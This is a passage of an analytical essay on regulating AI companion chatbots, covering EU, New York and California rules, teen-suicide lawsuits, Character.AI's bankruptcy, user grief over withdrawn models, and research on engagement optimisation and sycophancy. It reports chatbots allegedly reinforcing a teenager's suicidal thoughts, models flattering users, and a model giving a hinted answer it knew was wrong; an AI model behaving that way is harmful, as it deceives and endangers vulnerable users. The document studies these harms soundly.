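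The European Commission proposed similar protections in the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Its Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Social networks and games that include a companion could not activate it automatically or display it prominently to minors.

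Article 14 comes closer to naming relational harm than New York's law does. New York's law lists prohibited features, and a provider breaks it by offering one even if no child becomes dependent. Under Article 14, a provider would have to predict which designs are likely to cause dependence. That is hard because, as Roeingh notes, the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

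Both laws limit memory, because a companion that remembers yesterday's quarrel can seem to know its user. Article 14 would stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety requires it, so a chatbot could still take account of suicidal thoughts that a child had mentioned the night before. New York's text has no safety exception. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the forum thinks the law might prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child.

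Providers would have to assess risks before releasing a product and monitor it afterwards, but Article 14 would exempt micro and small enterprises from the monitoring. The exemption would spare start-ups some cost, but it is a poor fit for harm that appears during use. A small provider could predict in good faith that its design was safe and then have no duty under this article to check. The EU's usual definition of a small enterprise allows up to 49 staff, which is enough to run a companion app with a large audience. Parliament and the member states could still change the exemption before the proposal becomes law.

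### Lawsuits and fines

Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers have shaped the debate about liability. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts her allegation that a manipulative, human-like chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She also sued Google, which had close business ties to Character.AI.

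In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including negligence and product liability. She treated the app as a product for claims that alleged faults in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties later settled, and the case ended in October 2026. The ruling showed that a claim about a companion's design could survive an early challenge, but no jury decided whether the design had caused Sewell's death.

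Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and that OpenAI released a defective product without adequate warnings. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and bypassed its safeguards, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. The case still appears to be open. In October 2026, eight states also sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

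Regulators have used other general laws too. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective way to check their ages. The case supports the view that a regulator can act against a companion chatbot without waiting for a tier to cover it. But Luka could have corrected both violations without making Replika any less likely to cause dependence.

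### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A right to sue is worth less if the company cannot pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company cited high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts above $50 million and emphasises the cost of developing its products. The lawsuits seem to have contributed to the bankruptcy, but they were not its only cause.

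A US bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against a company, although governments can usually still enforce safety and consumer laws. The company may then sell its assets to pay creditors. People with injury claims generally wait behind lenders that hold collateral, then share what remains with other creditors.

In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI proposes to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer could then run the same characters for the same users without taking on every old claim against the company.

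Character.ai chose its buyers in early December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the platform includes 21 million user accounts. The two bids include $44.7 million in cash, which would not cover the reported debts unless the buyer took some of them over. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a court hearing on 7 and 8 December will decide whether the sales go ahead.

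A coalition of state attorneys general has objected, asking the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and any models trained on it. Jones argues that deleting children's conversations might not be enough, because a model may retain some of what it learned from them. If the judge agreed with the attorneys general, the company could not use bankruptcy to sell data it had obtained unlawfully.

The prospect of insolvency also weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a 10% risk of causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $50 million, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. It has a financial reason to spend up to $5 million on prevention, although prevention would be worth ten times that to everyone affected.

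Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring companion providers to carry insurance, which would also give insurers a reason to inspect them. New York's new law instead requires courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable, as far as the law allows, if the group deliberately and unreasonably structured itself to avoid liability and this would prevent recovery. That would not help when an independent provider runs out of money. In those cases, the attorney general's power to stop a harmful feature early matters more than the size of any later award.

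### Vague duties

Industry's most common complaint is that providers cannot obey a duty they do not understand. This objection applies both to a general duty to act in users' best interests and to New York's much more specific list. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would count as encouragement or as banned flattery. It also asks whether a single unexpected reply could make a provider liable, because the law covers features that produce the listed behaviour "at any point" in a conversation. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that companies might restrict tutoring and homework tools, and argues that the vague wording raises First Amendment concerns.

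Supporters can reply that many people already work under broad standards. Doctors must take reasonable care without a list of every possible mistake, and professional guidance and past cases clarify the standard over time. A provider also knows far more about its product than a legislator does, so it may be better placed to decide what care requires. A company that can run hundreds of experiments to find which messages bring users back can probably also test whether those messages make users less likely to see their friends.

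The comparison with medicine has limits, since doctors have had generations to work out good practice and companion providers have not. A cautious provider might remove warmth and memory altogether, even for people who benefit from them.

California has tried a compromise with Senate Bill 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026. The law generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that developers must also publish an annual assessment of risks to children and submit to independent audits. Brinsa points out that this gives a company a process for showing its efforts, which New York's law does not. The compromise seems more workable than a bare duty or an absolute ban, provided that auditors examine what happens to users, not just whether the paperwork exists.

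### Late lawsuits and uncertain causes

A lawsuit usually begins after someone has been hurt. Garcia sued eight months after her son's death, and her case lasted another two years. In that time a provider could release several new versions of its product, so a judgment might concern a chatbot that no longer existed.

A duty can still influence a company before anyone sues, because it applies from launch and fear of liability gives the company a reason to look for problems. Regulators also have tools that work faster than private lawsuits. New York's attorney general can seek an order against a planned feature, and the EU proposal would require an assessment before release. But these tools work only if someone notices the danger in time.

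Causation is harder to deal with. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that heavy use of a companion raised the yearly risk of a serious breakdown from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Among a million heavy users, 300 would have breakdowns in a year, and the companion would have caused 100 of them. The chance that it caused any particular breakdown would be only one in three. Without other evidence, every claim could fail, even though the product had seriously harmed 100 people.

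Transcripts could make some cases much stronger by showing, for instance, that a chatbot had discouraged a suicidal user from telling his parents. They would help less with gradual harm. Teo and colleagues argue that the law is better suited to a single harmful event because gradual harm has no obvious immediate cause. Maya might also struggle to show a loss that a court would compensate, since courts don't usually recognise losing touch with a sister as an injury.

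Supporters of general duties have good reason to rely on regulators as well as courts. A regulator can penalise a provider for using a banned feature without proving that it harmed a particular child. It can also compare thousands of users, which a family suing over one death can rarely do. But a regulator can penalise the use of a feature only if a rule identifies that feature, which brings back the kind of list that Fraser and colleagues consider too narrow.

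They also suggest that coroners record whether someone who died by suicide had been talking to a chatbot. These records would help researchers and regulators find out how often chatbots are involved, though they would not settle any individual case. Evidence of harms like Maya's would have to come from elsewhere, and much of it is in the conversation logs that providers hold.

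## The case for light regulation

Some people think legislators should hold back because so much evidence about relational harm is missing. They argue that companions already help many users, including by reducing loneliness in some trials, and that a law written now could take this help away to prevent harms that researchers have barely begun to measure. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, has made this case in the most detail, though it would still accept a fair amount of legislation.

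### ITIF's proposals

ITIF's argument starts with what users would have without a companion chatbot. Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice. She adds that a shortage of mental-health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) mentions other uses, such as practising social skills or trying out a side of one's personality that feels risky to show in public. When the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companions, Ambrose complained in Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* (2025) that the agency asked only about negative effects.

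She accepts that recent suicides and violence "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations". She wants Congress to make phones and computers offer a "child flag", a setting that tells apps a user is a minor without revealing the user's identity. Parents would get controls over time limits, rewards and flattering language. Companies would have to disclose paid content in a chatbot's replies and refer suicidal children to crisis services. For chatbots that provide mental-health care, she recommends a Utah law that calls for licensed therapists to take part in development and for testing to show no greater risk than therapy with a human. This demanding standard would not apply to ordinary companion chatbots.

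Ambrose opposes bans for minors, age checks for all users, compulsory time limits, and rules against sycophancy. She also opposes a general duty of care, because companies unsure what it requires might block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders, or sexuality to avoid lawsuits. California and New York have since enacted two of the bills she criticised.

ITIF has moved further from regulation on some points. Its May 2025 paper *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* called it reasonable to require clear disclosures and to tackle rewards that keep people online. By August 2026, Ambrose considered disclosures mostly ineffective and preferred parental controls to Colorado's ban on unpredictable rewards.

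Her defence of flattery is the weakest part of the argument. She cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and concludes that removing sycophancy would remove what attracts many users. A regulator could conclude the opposite, since this preference gives companies competing for users a reason to flatter them even when the advice is bad. Parental controls also don't protect an adult like Maya.

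### Replika in 2023

The strongest argument for light regulation is that restrictions can hurt people who are already attached to their chatbots. Replika is the best-studied example. Italy's order of 3 February 2023 concerned only Italian users' data, but the company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied, "let's change the subject". Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

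In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika forums from that January and February. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The researchers also found phrases that suggested mental-health problems, such as "I feel alone", in 4 of 3,072 posts (0.13%) before the update and 63 of 9,721 (0.65%) afterwards.

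A fivefold increase is worrying, but these posts still made up fewer than one in 150, and a phrase in a post does not establish a diagnosis. Posts mentioning refunds were five times as common as these. People who post on a Replika forum are also probably more attached than most users. The shift in mood does seem specific to the event, since posts did not turn comparably negative in the same weeks of 2022, but De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work cannot establish causation.

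In one experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and others read that it had not changed. Some in each group also read that they could return to the old version. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, from 0 to 100.

| Imagined update | No option to return | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
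| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning after a bad update but did not remove it. Replika had offered something similar in March 2023, when it let people who had joined before February restore their old companions. The experiment shows that the change itself can cause distress, at least when people imagine it, but not how long the distress lasts or whether it makes anyone ill.

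### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, then restored it for paying customers within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days, including one from a user who wished for a chance to say goodbye. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks.

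Lai also linked the manner of the removal to claims about users' rights. Such claims appeared in 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Language about grief did not follow this pattern. The 52% figure comes from only 31 posts, and 381 accounts wrote the whole sample, so it may reflect a small group of committed campaigners. A much larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% concerned experiences with GPT-4o, and 10% users' rights and AI governance.

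OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models let people adjust their warmth. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that some of those who still used GPT-4o protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

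### Character.AI and the Chinese apps

Nolan (2025) reported on 29 October that Character.AI would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and introduce a system to check ages. The company called ending the chats "the right thing to do" in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar. eSafety also lists a two-hour daily limit among the app's restrictions for teenagers.

ITIF presents this as a response to California's companion law, while Nolan emphasises the lawsuits against the company. Either account could support the claim that legal pressure takes away a source of comfort for young people. But the studies of Replika cannot show how much these teenagers lost. Participants in the two surveys had average ages of 31 and 52, and a 14-year-old might recover faster or more slowly than they would.

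China's rules of July 2026 offer a closer test of regulation, because several companies withdrew custom characters around the time the rules took effect. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 89 posts on the social network RedNote and their 3,430 comments and replies. Many users tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere from saved conversations and character descriptions, though one person who was advised to do this at home replied that they did not own a computer. Some who rebuilt their companions felt that the same one had come back, while others found that the new one used loving words without warmth or recalled events that had never happened.

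Some users blamed the regulators, while others suspected that companies were using the rules as an excuse to drop an unprofitable service, since rival apps stayed open. Yuan and colleagues do not claim that the rules caused any particular withdrawal. Many users would have accepted some regulation. They objected to treating adults like children and attachment like an illness, but suggested stronger protection for minors, longer notice and complete copies of their data. One would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges to keep an existing companion.

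### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Even a mild rule, such as New York's three-hourly reminder that a chatbot is not human or California's similar one for minors, may have side effects. In February 2026, *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky", an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and information. They argue that required reminders may not work and could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

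The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) describes two ways that reminding users they are talking to software could harm them. Most users of companion chatbots already know this, and many confide in their companion because they believe software will not judge them, so a reminder might encourage them to reveal more and become more attached. It might also remind a lonely person that no human is available. In extreme cases, the resulting distress could contribute to suicidal thoughts, and some users believe they could join their companion in an afterlife.

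The argument is based on research on attachment, but it is a warning about a possible effect, with no estimate of how often harm occurs. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect dependence and which wording would limit it without causing distress. They also do not argue for leaving companion chatbots unregulated. Campos-Castillo told The State News that the focus on adolescents was too narrow, because adults are also vulnerable at times such as retirement.

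Ambrose has a different objection to reminders, predicting that people will click through them as they do cookie banners. Both objections could be right, since reminders may upset some users and be ignored by others. They apply most strongly to repeated interruptions. Telling new users once that a companion is software, and requiring the chatbot to answer honestly when asked, would avoid much of the problem.

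### Free speech and age checks

ITIF expects some restrictions to violate the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to regulate speech. Ambrose argues that a law against "harmful" content either lets officials decide what children may read or makes companies guess what counts as harmful. She also expects legal challenges to mandatory time limits. She thinks bans also restrict adults who cannot prove their age or prefer to stay anonymous.

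These are predictions, and the Supreme Court has ruled both ways on related laws. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. Age checks for sexual role-play therefore look easier to defend than New York's rule against offering a child personal opinions. But neither case involved a chatbot, and the early ruling in Megan Garcia's lawsuit left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

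The privacy objection does not depend on how courts answer that question. To keep children out, a company has to check which users are adults, and a companion app may already hold what those users have told it about a marriage or a breakdown. Linking those conversations to an identity document would make a leak much more damaging. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would ban companions for minors, would also require users of general chatbots to provide identification or other "verifiable" age data, according to the Washington Examiner's *False GUARD*. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* adds that the bill gives parents no say in the decision. The bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026.

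There are less intrusive ways to identify minors, but each has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active, and an adult whom it mistakes for a minor can correct the error with a selfie. ITIF's child flag would collect less information, but it depends on parents switching it on. Every app would treat teenagers with inattentive parents as adults, and these teenagers may have the most reason to confide in a chatbot. Ambrose has a related objection to collecting children's conversations for their parents to read, which is that some parents do not have their children's interests at heart.

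### Grief as a sign of dependence

The distress that follows a withdrawal can also count against light regulation. If people become severely distressed when a company changes its software, they may already have depended on it too much. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. GPT-4o fits this warning well, because users campaigned to save a model that had become notorious for flattery. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes a user who kept trying to repair a changed companion, recognised the pattern as addiction and still could not stop.

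Defenders of companion chatbots reply that strong attachment is not in itself a disorder. People grieve for pets, and the 120 Replika users in one survey by De Freitas and colleagues expected to mourn a pet more than their companion. Ambrose notes that children commonly bond with television characters. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), regular users said that these relationships benefited their social health, while people who did not use companions saw them as harmful. Attached users may be poor judges of their own situation, but people who have never tried a companion are hardly better judges of it.

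Grief over losing a companion chatbot does not by itself show emotional dependence, because attachment counts as dependence only if it harms the person. If Maya's app closed tomorrow, she might be just as upset whether she had stopped answering her sister or still had dinner with her every week. A researcher would need to know how she lived before the closure, and a post about losing a companion may not mention that.

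If regulators wait for that evidence, withdrawing a harmful feature may distress more people. Suppose that withdrawal would seriously distress 1% of an app's users. A regulator who acted when the app had 100,000 users would distress 1,000 people, but one who waited until it had 10 million would distress 100,000. This strengthens Bernstein's case for approval before launch. Supporters of light regulation can answer that an early mistake might keep a helpful product from all 10 million, so the choice depends on how common harm and benefit are.

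Leaving companies alone would not protect attached users either. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o as a product decision, and Replika went much further than Italy's order required. These cases support rules about how a company ends or changes a companion, which would restrict far less than a ban. China already has requirements on notice of termination and copying data. Letting users return to the old version may help too, but only if the offer is real. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that people who thought a loss was reversible tended to keep trying to fix it, while those who saw it as final moved towards acceptance. A company that has decided to retire a companion would probably do better to give a firm date than to hint that it might come back.

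## Whether relational harm grows with model capability

Several of the five positions depend on a guess about whether relational harm grows with capability. People who want to add dependence to the tiers expect stronger models to cause more of it, while those who prefer duties on every provider expect small models to cause plenty. The answer also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

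The ideal experiment would give people companions that differed only in capability and follow the users for a year or more. Nobody appears to have published one. The existing evidence is about how people react to very weak systems, to models whose behaviour changed while their abilities stayed about the same, and to models of different sizes.

### Attachment to weak systems

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a program called ELIZA in 1966. It had no knowledge of the world and could not learn. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding a keyword in what the user typed and turning the sentence into a question. If someone typed that her mother made her unhappy, ELIZA might ask her to say more about her family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him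 to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

ELIZA offered little more than language, an exchange and a familiar social role. Fraser and colleagues consider these cues sufficient to trigger social responses, but add that they can also make people reflect on what they are talking to. This may be one reason many people try a chatbot without becoming attached. ELIZA is good evidence that people will confide in almost anything that answers them, but weaker evidence about dependence, since the well-known stories concern short sessions.

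The death of a Belgian father in 2023 is a more serious case. He had become very anxious about climate change, and he killed himself after several weeks of conversations with a character on the Chai app that was also named Eliza. Press reports linked the character to GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021. EleutherAI trained it on about 400 billion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives its training compute:

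6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP

GPT-J's training compute was about one seven-hundredth of the EU's threshold. Nobody can tell from one death how much the chatbot contributed. The link to GPT-J rests on reports of the case, although Chai's own research from the same month describes running a version of GPT-J on the app. If the reports are right, a model far below any capability tier was involved in one of the gravest cases so far.

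### Chai's experiments with small models

That research also shows how a company can make a weak model more compelling. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai tried to get people to talk for longer and come back more often. Chai began with a version of GPT-J trained further on novels, because training it on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. It then used user conversations to train a second model, a reward model, to predict whether a user would keep talking and would not ask for a different reply. At each turn the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

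The smallest reward model had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth of GPT-J's size. When it was used to help choose the chatbot's replies, new users were 30% more likely to use the app on the thirtieth day than users in a comparison group. For example, if 10 in every 100 users would have come back that day without it, 13 would have come back with it. The same chatbot wrote the replies in both groups, and only the method of choosing among them differed.

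Irvine and colleagues also found that training the reward model on more data about Chai users' habits lengthened conversations more than making the model larger. Ten times as much data raised the gain in conversation length by about 11 percentage points, while ten times as many parameters raised it by only 5. An extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, which can favour small models because they usually answer faster.

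A second Chai paper offers some evidence that larger models hold users' attention better. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared three models of 6 billion to 13 billion parameters with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they put at 175 billion. Alone, each small model held users' attention less well than GPT-3.5, even though Chai had tuned the small models for its app. But when the app picked one of the three at random to write each reply, the mixture beat GPT-3.5 on both engagement and retention, with about a twentieth of the computing power. Lu and colleagues think users liked the variety, since each model's replies were also influenced by the others' earlier ones.

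Chai benefits commercially if cheap models work well, and both papers measure engagement, not harm. Many of the people who came back probably enjoyed themselves. Still, the method doesn't require a highly capable model, and a company that selects replies because they keep people talking could easily select messages like the one that told Maya how much her companion had missed her.

### Changes in behaviour at similar capability

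OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts to improve how it responded to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the August version. The first two rows of the table below give the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies. The other rows give results from SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions.

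| Measure | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable replies on emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Acceptable replies on delusions, psychosis or mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Correct factual answers | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hallucination rate (false answers) | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Unacceptable replies on emotional reliance fell from 49.3% to 2.4% between the two versions, while factual accuracy fell slightly. A regulator who knew only how capable the versions were would have had no reason to treat them differently.

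The improvement is probably smaller in real use than the table suggests. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary conversations. The tests also assess only the replies, not their effects on users' lives, and someone encouraged to call a friend may never do so. SimpleQA measures only one narrow ability. Still, the comparison shows that a developer can greatly change how a model behaves towards attached users without making it noticeably better or worse at recalling facts.

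In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how people are affected when a model is made more or less "relationship-seeking". They controlled this trait by training a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal calculations. At positive settings the model joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user's life, while at negative settings it became formal and distant.

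They applied the vector to Llama 3.1 70B, a free model from Meta, at five strengths from −1 to +1, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On most of the twelve standard tests the researchers ran, scores across this range of strengths stayed within 2–5% of the original model's, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain why people responded differently.

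People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions scored about 10 points higher out of 100 on feeling understood than those who talked to the distant ones. They also scored 6 points higher on sadness when the week's conversations ended, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues were particularly concerned about participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour led one extra person to develop this pattern for every 23 exposed to it. When people also talked about personal and emotional subjects, the estimate was one extra person for every 11.

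These are possible early signs of dependence, but after a month the relationship-seeking versions had made no measurable difference to participants' emotional or social health. Attachment peaked at a setting of about +0.5 and was lower with the strongest version, perhaps because its effusiveness put people off. In tests over a wider range of settings, however, sycophancy rose steadily, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. A regulator who tested only for sycophancy would therefore have misidentified the version most likely to create attachment.

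Warmth can also make a model less truthful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with checkable answers on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories.

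On average, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points. The gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It was also wider than usual when the user sounded sad, which is worrying for a product that people turn to when they are unhappy.

Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and only Llama 8B did much worse, on the knowledge test. The models could still reach the right answers but more often failed to give them, so these errors came mainly from a change in propensity rather than a loss of capability. When Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies in a cold style, the errors mostly stayed level or fell, which suggests that warmth was responsible and not the extra training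 itself. They found signs of a similar trade-off when they instructed a model to be warm instead of training it, which is how companion apps often create their characters.

### How training produces sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that chatbots are trained to win people's approval. Developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which they prefer. They train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of people's choices.

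*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out how training can then exaggerate this taste for agreement. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for this kind of training. In the standard mathematical account, it changes the odds that a chatbot will agree with the user in the following way:

new odds = old odds × e^(Δr / β)

Here Δr is how much higher the reward model scores an agreeable reply than a candid one, and β is how firmly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. Suppose, as a simplification, that there are only two possible replies and people prefer the agreeable one 55% of the time. A typical reward model would score it higher by the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.2. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot originally agreed half the time, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. The chatbot then agrees 88% of the time,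 although people prefer agreement only 55% of the time.

The timing of feedback may add to the problem. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Developers who collect ratings after a single conversation would overestimate how much people want relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

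Recent work has challenged the idea that user approval is the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by about 4 points on average.

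These models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. Other models had written many of the example answers, and preference training may already have made those models sycophantic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the sycophancy originally came from users' approval and was passed on through the data.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) partly reconciles these findings by separating two behaviours in thirteen versions of open models. Every model deferred to claims in the prompt even before it was trained to act as an assistant. Before that training, models rarely gave up a stated answer when the user objected, but every later version did. Yang and colleagues, however, found high rates of this second behaviour before assistant training too. The two papers may disagree because models at this stage often produce muddled replies,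 which are hard to score.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded how agreeable the replies were in three large collections of human choices. In the collection with the largest gap, people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, and in the remaining cases the two were equally agreeable. In another collection the gap was 1.5 percentage points. People often favoured agreement when the user was right, which is reasonable.

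Developers increasingly use a language model in place of human judges, which can also introduce sycophancy. When the Meta researchers asked a model to write marking criteria for "supportiveness", it produced instructions to reward replies that validated the user's views. They then trained a small model using criteria for 20 values, with one version emphasising each value and another suppressing it. The emphasised version led to more unwarranted agreement in all 20 cases, by an average of 3 points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, so the result shows that marking criteria can cause sycophancy, but not how common this is.

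This dispute matters more for fixing sycophancy than for the question of tiers, because each account traces most of the problem to the training material and rewards that developers choose. One result, however, suggests a link with capability. In one of the three model families that Yang and colleagues studied, the largest late rise in agreement with users' opinions, nearly 12 points, came from a final training stage that rewards answers a computer can check. Developers use this method to improve reasoning. The same stage made little difference in another family.

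### Sycophancy and model size

Early studies suggested that larger models were more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites several, beginning with Perez and colleagues (2022). *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that models endorsed plainly wrong sums if the user did, even though nearly all of them rejected the same sums when the user gave no opinion. It suggests that size might matter because larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the user's opinion.

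Two later studies of models that interpret pictures as well as text reached opposite conclusions about whether sycophancy grows with model size. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) found that most models became more sycophantic as they grew, though they also became less likely to accept a claim because an authority had made it. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found a very strong relationship between smaller size and greater sycophancy, but it compared only a handful of small models on the narrow task of scoring pictures of fantasy characters.

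*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports that stronger models were more likely to follow a wrong hint on hard math problems. GPT-3.5 never did so on those problems, but on easier ones it followed 24–32% of wrong hints. The paper's explanation is that a model needs some skill to build a plausible argument for a wrong answer. In the eight failures whose reasoning the study examined, the strong model found the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hinted answer anyway. With so few cases, this result is only suggestive.

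*SyPS* (2026) measured how much social cues in a prompt changed models' answers. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive, but models with 7 billion to 14 billion differed widely, so size alone would have been a poor guide to which of those were least sensitive.

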